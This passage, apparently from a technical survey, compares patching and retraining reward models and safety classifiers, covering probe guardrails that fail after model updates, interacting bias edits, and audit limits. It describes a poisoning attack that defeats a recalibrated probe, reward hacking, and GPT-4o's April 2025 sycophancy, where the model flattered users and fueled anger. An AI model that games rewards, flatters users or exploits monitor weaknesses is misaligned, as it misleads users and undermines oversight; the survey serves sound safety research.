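Sun and colleagues describe the transfer as strong because the borrowed features raised accuracy on the Hard split in all five models, but those features also lowered overall accuracy in four of the five, by 2.2 to 6.5 points. Each model's own features changed overall accuracy by less than two points in either direction. In Tulu, the borrowed features raised Hard accuracy from 33.9 to 62.3 percent but lowered Easy accuracy from 91.9 to 54.2 percent, so the model ended up preferring plain answers. Its accuracy on Normal fell by ten points, so it also got worse at judging content. The features may respond to the same Markdown symbols in every model, but each reward model uses them differently.

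The procedure transfers better than the features do. Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure on a Gemma-based reward model, using an autoencoder made for Gemma. Accuracy on Hard rose from 39.1 to 44.8 percent, and accuracy on Normal barely changed.

Even a new direction may not give the same control in a related model. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Liu and Sreedhar studied cognitive biases such as ignoring base rates. They added a multiple of a bias direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered questions. The model gave the biased answer between 31 and 69 percent of the time, depending on the multiple. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a related model trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, the same kind of intervention changed the rate by only five points, with no consistent trend. A linear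 classifier could still detect the bias in that model's activations. Both models generate text, so the result may not hold for reward models, and Liu and Sreedhar note that a stronger or more flexible intervention might have worked. Still, the result suggests that developers should test an edit's effect on scores after changing the base model, even if they can still find the attribute.

Retrained weights don't carry over to a new base model either. A developer can keep the data in both cases, whether that is a few hundred contrasting pairs for a patch or a corrected preference dataset for retraining. Neither dataset guarantees the same result on the new base, as the differences among the three Skywork models show.

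### Classifiers that read an updated chatbot

When a developer updates a chatbot, a guardrail that reads text can stay in place, but a probe, which reads the chatbot's activations, may stop working. The usual measure in this research is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chatbots, froze the probes and updated the chatbots in 12 ways. Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, rarely mattered. Depending on the kind of quantization, 0.8 to 3.3 percent of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC. After fine-tuning with small adapters, 43 to 54 percent lost that much. Probes for personal information got worse most often, with large drops in 57 percent of all tests, compared with 36 percent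 for harmful requests.

Replacing a whole model does not always cause such losses. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to eight successors. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but on the main test AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A probe depends only on the part of the activations along its direction, and much of the rotation was toward directions in which the prompts barely differ. The test did not include personal information, which accounted for nearly half of Duan's large drops.

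A guardrail probe can fail seriously after a model update even if its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while updating the model. When Mistral-7B went from its base version to its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while AUC fell by only 0.006.

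AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the false-positive rate depends on where they lie. If the scores of harmless prompts roughly follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the false-positive rate at threshold τ is

1 − Φ((τ − μ) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 1 percent rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the gap shrinks to 1.03 and the rate becomes 15 percent. Harmful prompts move up by the same amount, so the order doesn't change. In real updates the spread of the scores changes too. Allowing for both changes predicted the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90 percent of 63 tests.

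Shire and Kim ran 18 tests on 16 updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in nine of the ten tests that started from a base model and in one of the other eight. Updates between later versions usually raised the rate less, though these tests also used different data and input formats. After one of these later updates, from the first to the second instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the probe flagged far fewer harmless prompts, but the share of harmful ones it caught fell from 74 to 37 percent. Safety training can be especially disruptive. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of general training.

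One of the three repairs the studies tested is to reset the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model. In the nine tests from the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, this brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2 percent of its target. Resetting the threshold can't restore lost detection, and it depends on the stored prompts being clean. With 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts can push it above the scores of all the harmless ones. After this attack, the probe caught less than 2 percent of harmful prompts.

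Realignment runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In Duan's tests it repaired all 111 probes that needed it, though the standard was fairly lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUC or got above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that realignment didn't reliably fix the false-positive rate. The rate stayed off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the map and in 13 of 27 with another. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore reset its threshold too.

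Retraining the probe on the updated model's activations requires labelled prompts. In Duan's tests, retraining recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC, while realignment recovered about 92 to 102 percent for the personal-information probes. In Shire and Kim's tests, where little AUC had been lost, retraining typically raised AUC by about 0.002. Patching therefore does about as well as retraining here, provided the developer uses a measure that detects damaged probes. In Shire and Kim's wider set of tests across layers, a check based on AUC detected only 2 percent of the damaged probes. Comparing how many stored harmless prompts crossed the threshold before and after the update detected 94 percent.

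The repairs are harder when the new model comes from a different family. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested moving probes between models using only unlabelled text. Simple probes with no settings to tune transferred at least as well as tuned ones, and aligning the two models' activations more closely didn't necessarily improve transfer.

### Thresholds and temperatures when the inputs change

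A temperature can overfit the data used to choose it, as *ConformalGuard* warns and as Liu, Huang and colleagues' guardrail tests with XSTest showed. Hu's temperatures for content moderators varied little over 20 random splits of the same data. The temperature for Mistral-7B, for example, averaged 5.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4. This is only weak evidence that the temperatures would suit new inputs, because both halves of each split came from the same benchmarks.

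Thresholds have the same weakness. Shire and Kim cite work by Luo and colleagues on detectors that read a model's internal harmfulness scores. As the inputs changed, a detector with a frozen threshold could lose more F1 than its scores lost in AUC.

Whether a developer can correct for a shift without new labels depends on what has changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, treats the possibilities as separate hypotheses. If only the share of harmful texts changes, from π to π′, there is an exact correction:

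new logit = old logit + ln[π′ / (1 − π′)] − ln[π / (1 − π)].

Suppose a developer calibrated a classifier on data that was half harmful, but 1 percent of real traffic is harmful. If only that proportion differs, the correction subtracts 4.6 from every logit, which lowers a 95 percent probability of harm to 16 percent. If the mix of topics changes but people would still label each text the same way, the developer can instead give more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic, provided the old data contains some. A new way of disguising harmful requests breaks the assumptions behind both methods, so the developer needs new labels.

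*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares a patch with retraining under the same data shift, but it studies a language model's confidence in its own answers. On unfamiliar data, temperature scaling only partly reduced Mistral-7B's overconfidence, while training the model to be calibrated brought its confidence close to its accuracy. There is no equivalent result for safety classifiers. Sangfor's six update rounds show that a retrained guardrail can learn new threats, but Ming and colleagues didn't compare it with the old guardrail using a new threshold or temperature.

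### A direct comparison of patching and retraining

None of these studies compares a patched reward model with a retrained one after the policy or base model changes. A suitable experiment would take one reward model with a known length bias and make two corrected versions from the same examples, one by editing the head and one by fine-tuning. Researchers would freeze both versions and test them separately on the old policy's responses to prompts from a new domain and on a new policy's responses to the old prompts. To test a change of base model, they would train two reward models on the new base, one on the original preferences and then patched with a newly estimated edit, and the other on the corrected preferences.

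After each change, they would also update both methods on the same few hundred new examples, since the main attraction of a patch is that updating it takes few resources. They would measure how strongly score correlates with length among answers to the same prompt, measure accuracy on pairs with matching style, and count corrected and newly wrong judgments separately.

For a guardrail, the experiment would compare four versions on the same new traffic: the frozen original, one with a new threshold, one with a new temperature and threshold, and one retrained on new labels. *UniGuard* distinguishes new kinds of content, new input formats and new policies, which is a useful way to divide the tests. Each version would have to flag the same share of harmless texts, so that the versions can be compared by how many harmful texts they catch.

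## What happens when several patches are applied together

Most reward models have more than one fault, and correcting one bias can push the policy towards another, so developers have good reason to combine patches. But two patches that work well alone can together overcorrect, or they can undo each other, because they overlap in what they remove or because one changes the scores that the other was designed for.

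### Why the order of edits can matter

Suppose a reward head applies weights w = (1, 1, 1) to three numbers from the hidden state: length, formatting and quality. The length direction is a = (1, 0, 0). The formatting direction is b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) because the formatted answers it was estimated from were also longer than the plain ones.

Removing a leaves (0, 1, 1), which gives length no weight. The new head has a weight of 0.8 along b, so then removing b subtracts 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 1). The length bias is back at about half its original strength, with its sign reversed. If the developer removes b first and then a, the result is (0, −0.12, 1), which gives length no weight and slightly penalizes formatting.

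In general, if c = a·b is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, removing a and then b leaves a weight along a of

−c · [w·b − c(w·a)].

The leftover weight along a is zero if the directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, only the last edit is sure to hold. Each further round of both edits multiplies the leftover by c², which is 0.36 here, so after three rounds the weight along a is −0.06.

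A developer could also calculate both corrections from the original head and subtract their sum. The order then makes no difference, as *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) points out for vectors added to a language model's activations. But the result is (−0.84, −0.12, 1), which is worse than either sequence because it subtracts the shared part twice. Two teams that develop patches separately and then merge them could easily make this mistake.

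### Removing several directions jointly

The solution is to remove the whole plane that contains both directions, which leaves (0, 0, 1). Fein and colleagues do this with the Gram-Schmidt procedure. It keeps a, subtracts from b the part along a, and scales the remainder to length one, which gives (0, 1, 0). The two directions are now perpendicular, so removing one doesn't affect the other. Starting from b gives a different perpendicular pair that spans the same plane, so the final head is the same.

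HARVE finds its perpendicular directions by singular value decomposition instead. Liu and colleagues put the flaw directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V and factor it as

V = UΣQᵀ.

The columns of U are the perpendicular directions. Each has a singular value, listed in Σ, which is small if the original directions have little component along that column. HARVE drops a column only if its singular value is below 0.000001, so in practice it drops only exact duplicates.

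Removing two nearly identical directions together can also remove something the developer wants to keep. Suppose a developer has one length direction from maths answers, a = (1, 0, 0), and another from open questions, where the longer answers were slightly better, d = (0.96, 0, 0.28). Removing a alone leaves the weight on quality at 1, and removing d alone leaves it at 0.65. Removing both leaves (0, 1, 0), a head that ignores quality, because d mixes length with quality and the plane spanned by a and d therefore contains the quality direction.

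The singular values here, 1.4 and 0.2, are a warning sign. If the developer removes only the direction with the large singular value, the head becomes (−0.12, 1, 0.84), which keeps most of the weight on quality. The number of directions removed matters less than what they contain, since four random directions in a hidden state with 4,096 entries would hold on average only about a thousandth of the head's squared length.

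### Combined edits in real reward models

Fein and colleagues combined their edits for length, hedging, position and stated confidence. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent, the same as with the length edit alone. That loss is well within the wide five-point margin of their test for harm. The smallest of the three Skywork models, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, lost 1.7 points. Its results with each edit alone add up to a loss of only 0.5 points, so the combination may have done extra damage, but a difference that small could also be chance.

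The overlap between the edits is clearer in the sizes of the scores. In one of the Skywork models, preferred responses originally scored 20.2 points higher than rejected ones on average. The position edit alone reduced this gap by 8.4 points, the hedging edit by 15.0 and the length edit by 0.4. Because the head is linear, the combined edits would reduce the gap by the sum of these amounts, 23.7 points, if they removed perpendicular directions. They reduced it by only 15.2. Without Gram-Schmidt, these edits could have interfered as in the toy example.

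A result from HARVE seems to show the opposite, with a combined removal having more effect than the sum of its parts. Liu and colleagues estimated a general style direction by contrasting long responses with short ones, then split each flaw direction into a part along that style direction and a remainder. Removing the style direction lowered the sound answer's win rate on targeted flaws by 0.8 points, removing the remainders raised it by 5.3, and removing the undivided flaw directions raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking comes from directions that interact.

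A simpler explanation is that the win rate depends only on which answer scores higher. Suppose a flawed answer leads by one point and each part of the direction contributes 0.6 to that lead. Removing either part leaves the flawed answer ahead by 0.4, so the win rate doesn't change. Removing both puts the sound answer ahead by 0.2, so the ranking changes even though the two effects on the score just add up.

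The experiment showed that applying only part of a patch can be worse than applying none. In InternLM2-1.8B, removing only the style direction lowered the win rate by 15.4 points, while removing the full flaw directions raised it by 19.6 points. Because the experiment divided single directions, it provides little evidence about combining patches for different biases.

BiasReducer chooses edits for each dataset and applies them one at a time, starting with the attribute that seems to matter most. Liu and colleagues' two-point limit on lost accuracy covers all the edits together. If a new edit would exceed the limit, the procedure first weakens that edit, then tries weakening the strongest earlier one. If neither works, it skips the new edit. An edit's strength therefore depends on its place in the order. For one Skywork model, the length edit had a strength of 1.5 on Arena-StyleConflict, where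 it came first, and 0.5 on RM-Bench Hard, where it came third.

Allowing six edits instead of two changed the mean gain on each of three benchmarks by at most 1.1 points, but the gain for some individual models changed a lot. The table shows the gain on Arena-StyleConflict, in percentage points, for different edit limits.

| Reward model | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits | 6 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
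| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 16.35 | 19.60 | 20.80 | 16.75 | 13.00 |
| GRM-3B | 5.95 | 9.85 | 10.90 | 7.35 | 6.15 |
| RM-Mistral | 31.35 | 39.85 | 34.20 | 35.75 | 35.40 |
| InternLM2-7B | 16.30 | 7.10 | 13.75 | 18.85 | 20.05 |
| GRM-8B | 8.40 | 11.95 | 13.05 | 11.05 | 12.45 |

InternLM2-7B scored 9.2 points lower when a second edit was allowed. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, that is about 92 more wrong judgments, too many to attribute to chance. The second edit may have partly undone the first, or the procedure may have weakened the first edit to stay within the accuracy limit. Computing the edits jointly could prevent one from undoing another, even when their strengths differ. This method would make the smallest change to the head that leaves the intended share of the original weight along each edited direction. In the toy example, removing all of the weight along a and half of the weight along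 b this way gives (0, 0.875, 1).

Shinoda and colleagues corrected five biases at once by fixing neurons at their median values. The order of the corrections can't matter, because fixing a neuron at the same value twice has no further effect. The corrections can still interact, since later layers respond to all the fixed neurons together. One of the five biases was a preference for many paragraph breaks. On RewardBench pairs where the better response had fewer breaks, accuracy fell from 90.7 to 89.6 percent for GRM and from 75.6 to 74.9 percent for FsfairX. Accuracy rose slightly on pairs where the better response had more breaks. The edit therefore seems to have slightly strengthened a bias it was meant to reduce. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the corrections interfered with each other, and leave the question to future work.

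They also left out one correction at a time, used FsfairX to choose the training pairs for a Llama policy, and measured the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The win rate was 37.8 percent with the unedited reward model and 39.5 percent with all five corrections. It was 37.1 percent without the length correction and the same without the exclamation mark correction, so in both cases the other four together did no better than no edit. If the corrections worked independently, the losses from leaving out each one would add up to the total gain of 1.7 points, but they add up to 6.7. This could be a sign of interaction, but it could also be noise, because with 805 prompts a plain win rate near 40 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

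Developers who edit only the reward head can check for interactions with little compute. They can save the hidden states of the test responses once, and scoring a response with any edited head then takes one weighted sum. Seven edits at fixed strengths have 128 possible combinations, few enough to test them all. Edits to earlier layers require a new run of the model for each combination, and Shinoda and colleagues' test required training a new policy each time.

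### Evidence from steering language models

Researchers have studied combined edits more thoroughly in language models that generate text. The usual method there is to add a steering vector to the model's activations, for example to make its answers more concise or more formal.

The directions for different traits often overlap. *ORBIT* (2026) measured a cosine of 0.46 between the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between those for a concise and an expert one. Cosines of this size would matter in a reward head. If the head had a weight of 1 along each of two directions with a cosine of 0.46, removing the first direction and then the second would leave a weight of −0.25 along the first. With a cosine of −0.45, the remaining weight would be 0.65, so most of the original bias would return with the same sign.

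Results for combined vectors are mixed. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), applying two vectors together weakened the traits by at least 15 percent with every method tested, and one trait often dominated. Many of the answers were also somewhat incoherent, possibly because vectors in different layers amplified each other. *SYNC* (2026), in its account of earlier work, favors separate layers because the vectors then disturb each other less. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) gave each vector its own layer and strength, and found that vectors for different attributes, such as language and conciseness, combined reliably in four models.

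These findings apply to reward models only in part. If a developer adds a vector v to the hidden state just before the reward head, every score changes by the same amount:

w·(h + v) + b = (w·h + b) + w·v.

Adding any number of vectors leaves the rankings unchanged, so steering vectors can't interfere with each other there. The findings are more relevant to edits in earlier layers, such as SteerRM's. But SteerRM switches features off instead of adding a fixed vector, and a reward model produces a score, which can't become incoherent the way text can.

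### Patches that rely on older scores

A calibration layer can fail when someone edits the model beneath it. Suppose answers of 500 characters score 1.0 on average and answers of 2,000 characters score 2.2, and a length regression subtracts 1.2 from the longer answers to correct for this. If a developer then edits the reward head so that both lengths score the same on average, the old regression still subtracts 1.2. The combined system now has a bias toward shorter answers as large as the original bias toward longer ones.

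Refitting the regression takes seconds and solves this problem, but the two patches can still be based on different definitions of length bias. In the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the edit raises the scores of long correct answers, and a regression fitted to the trend across all prompts would lower them again. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, where the edit strengthened that trend, a refitted regression would probably subtract more than before. A developer should choose one definition of the bias before applying both corrections.

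Edits also change the scale of the scores. In one Skywork model, the combined edit reduced the average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.0. A penalty of 0.001 points per character takes one more point from an answer that is 1,000 characters longer. One point was 5 percent of the average gap before the edit and is 20 percent after it, so the same penalty is four times as strong relative to the gap. GRPO wouldn't correct this, because it rescales the total reward after the penalty is subtracted.

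A patch that shifts all scores equally preserves their ranking but can change which ones cross a fixed threshold. The hedging edit raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's average score by about one point for both preferred and rejected responses, so the gap between them barely changed. This is harmless when the model is used to choose the better of two answers, but some developers also use reward models to filter training data, and a fixed cutoff would then let more responses through. Similarly, if a patch raised a safety classifier's logits by one point, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would start blocking texts to which it had previously given a 27 percent probability of being harmful.

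The same thing happens when a developer replaces the classifier and keeps the old settings. If the old classifier was overconfident and the new one is well calibrated, the old temperature makes the new one underconfident, so with a high threshold it lets through texts it should block. Developers can avoid these errors by changing the weights or activations first, then refitting the calibration layer, and setting the threshold last.

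### The April 2025 sycophancy update

Developers who retrain face the same problem, because they also combine changes they tested separately. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests many small changes to the training process independently for each update, then combines them in one model and evaluates the result. The model is trained by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape its behavior. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of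 answers.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal, based on user ratings, probably made the shift larger because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

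Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one. A new signal that favors the flattering answer by 0.8 leaves the honest one ahead by 0.2, and another that favors it by 0.3 leaves a lead of 0.7. With both signals added, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. A new signal can also weaken the main one without favoring flattery. OpenAI doesn't say which training algorithm it used, but GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. If a new signal varies as much as the main one and is uncorrelated with it, the main signal's contribution to each advantage falls by 29 percent, even though its weight stays the same.

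OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

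The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Removing the new signal from the reward wouldn't have helped by then, because the model had already learned from it.

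OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavior or personality problems, even when the metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early. It didn't publish results from training the model with each change left out in turn, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings rather than the other changes.

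## Why a patch can pass its tests and still fail in training

OpenAI could have caught the sycophancy in its April 2025 update by measuring it in the updated model's answers. Developers who patch a reward model often test the patch less directly, by checking whether the corrected scores look right on stored responses. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this check can't show that the patch worked, no matter how many features it covers.

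### Why the correction always passes its own test

The argument describes each response by a list of measurable features φ₁ to φ_K, such as length, stated confidence and flattery. Linear reliance is the strength with which a reward model's score r depends on each feature, as estimated by a least-squares regression over the audit distribution. It consists of the coefficients g that bring

g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + g_Kφ_K

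as close as possible to r. A single-axis correction is any change to the reward that brings one chosen coefficient closer to zero. The standard version subtracts that feature's whole contribution:

r′ = r − g_i φ_i.

Repeating the regression on r′ with the same responses gives a coefficient of exactly zero for feature i and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so it would happen even if the correction had made the reward worse.

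The coefficient may not be zero on other responses. Suppose a reward model's score rises by one point per hundred words up to 300 words and then stays flat. If all the stored answers are shorter than 300 words, the regression estimates an effect of one point per hundred words, and subtracting it removes the effect of length on those answers completely. But if the policy writes answers of 300 to 500 words, where the audit has no data, the correction creates a bias against length, lowering the score by one point for each extra hundred words.

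### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the best policy under the original reward with the best policy under the corrected one. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one other changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
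| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

Contaminated success is easy to mistake for success because the policy is better overall. Developers can find the cause of overcorrection by repeating the test with weaker corrections. If any of these improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature carried real information about quality.

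The outcome can also depend on the audit data used to fit the correction. In a simulation whose reward included a squared term, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average of the targeted feature in the audit data, from −1.5 to 0. The estimated reliance rose from −1.40 to 1.00, and the outcome changed from contaminated success to harmful substitution.

### What stored responses can't reveal

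According to the main theorem, no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, bias substitution or overcorrection. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates on stored pairs, correlations with length and any combination of them, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every stored response.

The proof constructs four cases with the same reward, the same correction and the same audit data. Only the starting policy differs. There are three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The original reward is their sum, the corrected reward leaves out length, and only quality matters to users. If the features of the starting policy's responses follow a bell curve with mean zero and covariance Σ, training on a reward with weights c moves their averages to

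Σc / β.

Rewarding length therefore also increases any feature that is more common in the starting policy's longer responses, and decreases any feature that is less common in them. Removing the reward for length removes these side effects. The table shows the result for β = 1, with every feature scaled to a standard deviation of one.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
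|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each audit score is the same in all four rows because the audit uses the stored responses, while the outcome depends on correlations in the starting policy.

"Substitution" is an odd name for the third row, because the correction reduced both biases. Average confidence fell from 1.5 under the original reward to 1.0 under the corrected one. The row still counts as substitution because the definition includes any change in another spurious feature, in either direction. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, the proof would still hold, but confidence would rise from 0.5 to 1.0. Developers should worry about that case, which is plausible for real policies because hedging adds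 words.

The theorem rules out a guarantee from audits, but it doesn't show that they are usually misleading. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against them. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. That makes the benchmark useful for discarding bad reward models but not for certifying a particular correction.

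The proof also assumes that the audit data come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If the starting policy generated the stored responses and β is known, a developer can estimate the averages after training by weighting each response by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting policy rarely generates, which is where reward hacking tends to occur.

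Rankings also don't capture the scale of the scores. Halving every score changes no ranking, but in the formula for the best policy it has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy stays closer to its starting point. GRPO avoids this problem because it divides by the spread of the scores.

### What would be enough

Developers can identify the outcome, however, if they also examine responses from two policies, one optimized on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, and compare their true quality and the average of every listed feature. The proof is short because these comparisons define the outcomes.

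Both results assume that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates another, and that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. The last assumption is only roughly true of text, since a ten-character answer can't contain twenty exclamation marks. Both results also describe the best possible policy under each reward, which real training only approximates.

The positive result also requires a measure of true quality and a list of the spurious features. The measure is hard to get, since developers usually train on a reward model because measuring true quality is expensive. If none of the listed features change, the developer has learned nothing about features that aren't on the list.

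### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on a general set of prompts. The reward was the score from a frozen eight-billion-parameter Skywork model, minus λ points per hundred tokens. They did 12 runs, using four random seeds for each of three values of λ. The table shows averages over the seeds. Stated confidence is the probability the policy gave for its own trivia answers, and the separation score is the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

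| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Calibration error (%) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Separation score | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned under pushback (%) | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

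Trivia accuracy fell and confidence rose only when training included the penalty, which didn't affect multiple-choice accuracy. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user objected, didn't change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the λ = 8 result as harmful substitution, in which overconfidence replaced length. But the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and the fall in accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 points. They did not test whether the reward model favored confidence more strongly in the trained policy's responses. Their explanation, that reward models score hedged answers lower and a length penalty lowers those scores further, is reasonable but indirect. They also didn't count refusals, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

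The strength of the penalty, λ, also matters. Lamparth and colleagues fixed it in advance instead of estimating how much the model relied on length. Training without the penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 brought them back to about their original length, with a drop in TriviaQA accuracy that could have been due to chance. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which made responses shorter than they had been before any training. The damage may therefore come more from creating a bias towards brevity than from removing a bias towards length.

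Other work offers some independent support. Wang and colleagues, whom the paper cites, audited the same Skywork model and found ten attributes that it rewarded but a stronger language model rated unfavorably, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. A policy penalized for length therefore had other biases to exploit. Miao and colleagues applied a similar length penalty to three other policies and saw quality decline late in training, this time with excessive refusals. They gave examples of the refusals but didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

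### Re-testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested Huang and colleagues' length regression and Fein and colleagues' projection by having five reward models choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. The regression removed the length trend across prompts but not within them. The table shows the regression's results for each model: the correlation between score and length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the length-controlled win rate of the corrected model's choices against the original model's, and the accuracy of the chosen answers on grade-school maths.

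| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate (%) | Maths before (%) | Maths after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4 | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7 | 71.5 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 66.2 |

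The regression reversed the bias in all three Skywork models. Two of the five reward models made significantly worse choices on AlpacaEval and two made better ones, although every win rate was within two percentage points of 50%. On the maths problems, the remaining correlation was positive for all five. The projection did better, but it too made AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices worse. Lamparth and Fein helped develop the projection, and they ran the regression at its default strength for every model.

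These failures don't depend on the impossibility theorem. An auditor with several stored responses per prompt could have calculated the correlation within each prompt and seen the reversal without optimizing any policy. Much of the practical problem may therefore be poor audit statistics, which are easier to fix.

### The survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning. None of the papers reported both results needed to certify a success: that the true quality of the policy's responses rose, and that the other spurious features on a stated list didn't change.

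In five of the papers' methods, quality fell in at least one setting. For the regression and the projection, the evidence comes from the re-test. Another 12 papers reported better policies but didn't check enough other features to rule out substitution. This group includes ODIN, RRM and CROME, which all retrain the reward model. RRM tracked response length, and CROME tracked length and refusals of harmless requests. The remaining 13 papers didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses. Nobody measured the policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the length-penalty experiment.

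A missing measurement isn't evidence that a patch failed, and the standard is strict. If a developer tracks ten independent features and flags any change outside a 95 percent confidence interval, a correction that changes none of them still has about a 40 percent chance of being flagged. Lamparth and colleagues accept such false alarms to avoid missing a real substitution. A developer with a limited budget might reasonably flag only changes above a minimum size.

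### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers found a similar effect in image classifiers before anyone studied it in reward models. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue, or shortcut, can make it depend more on another. They called this a Whac-a-Mole dilemma. One of their datasets contains pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object are clues to the type of car.

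Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength, and the classifier is right when the cues for the correct answer outweigh those against it. Suppose the car itself has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 2. If only the background is misleading, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the classifier is right. After training on edited pictures that teach it to ignore the object, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier is wrong because the object no longer offsets the background, whose weight hasn't changed.

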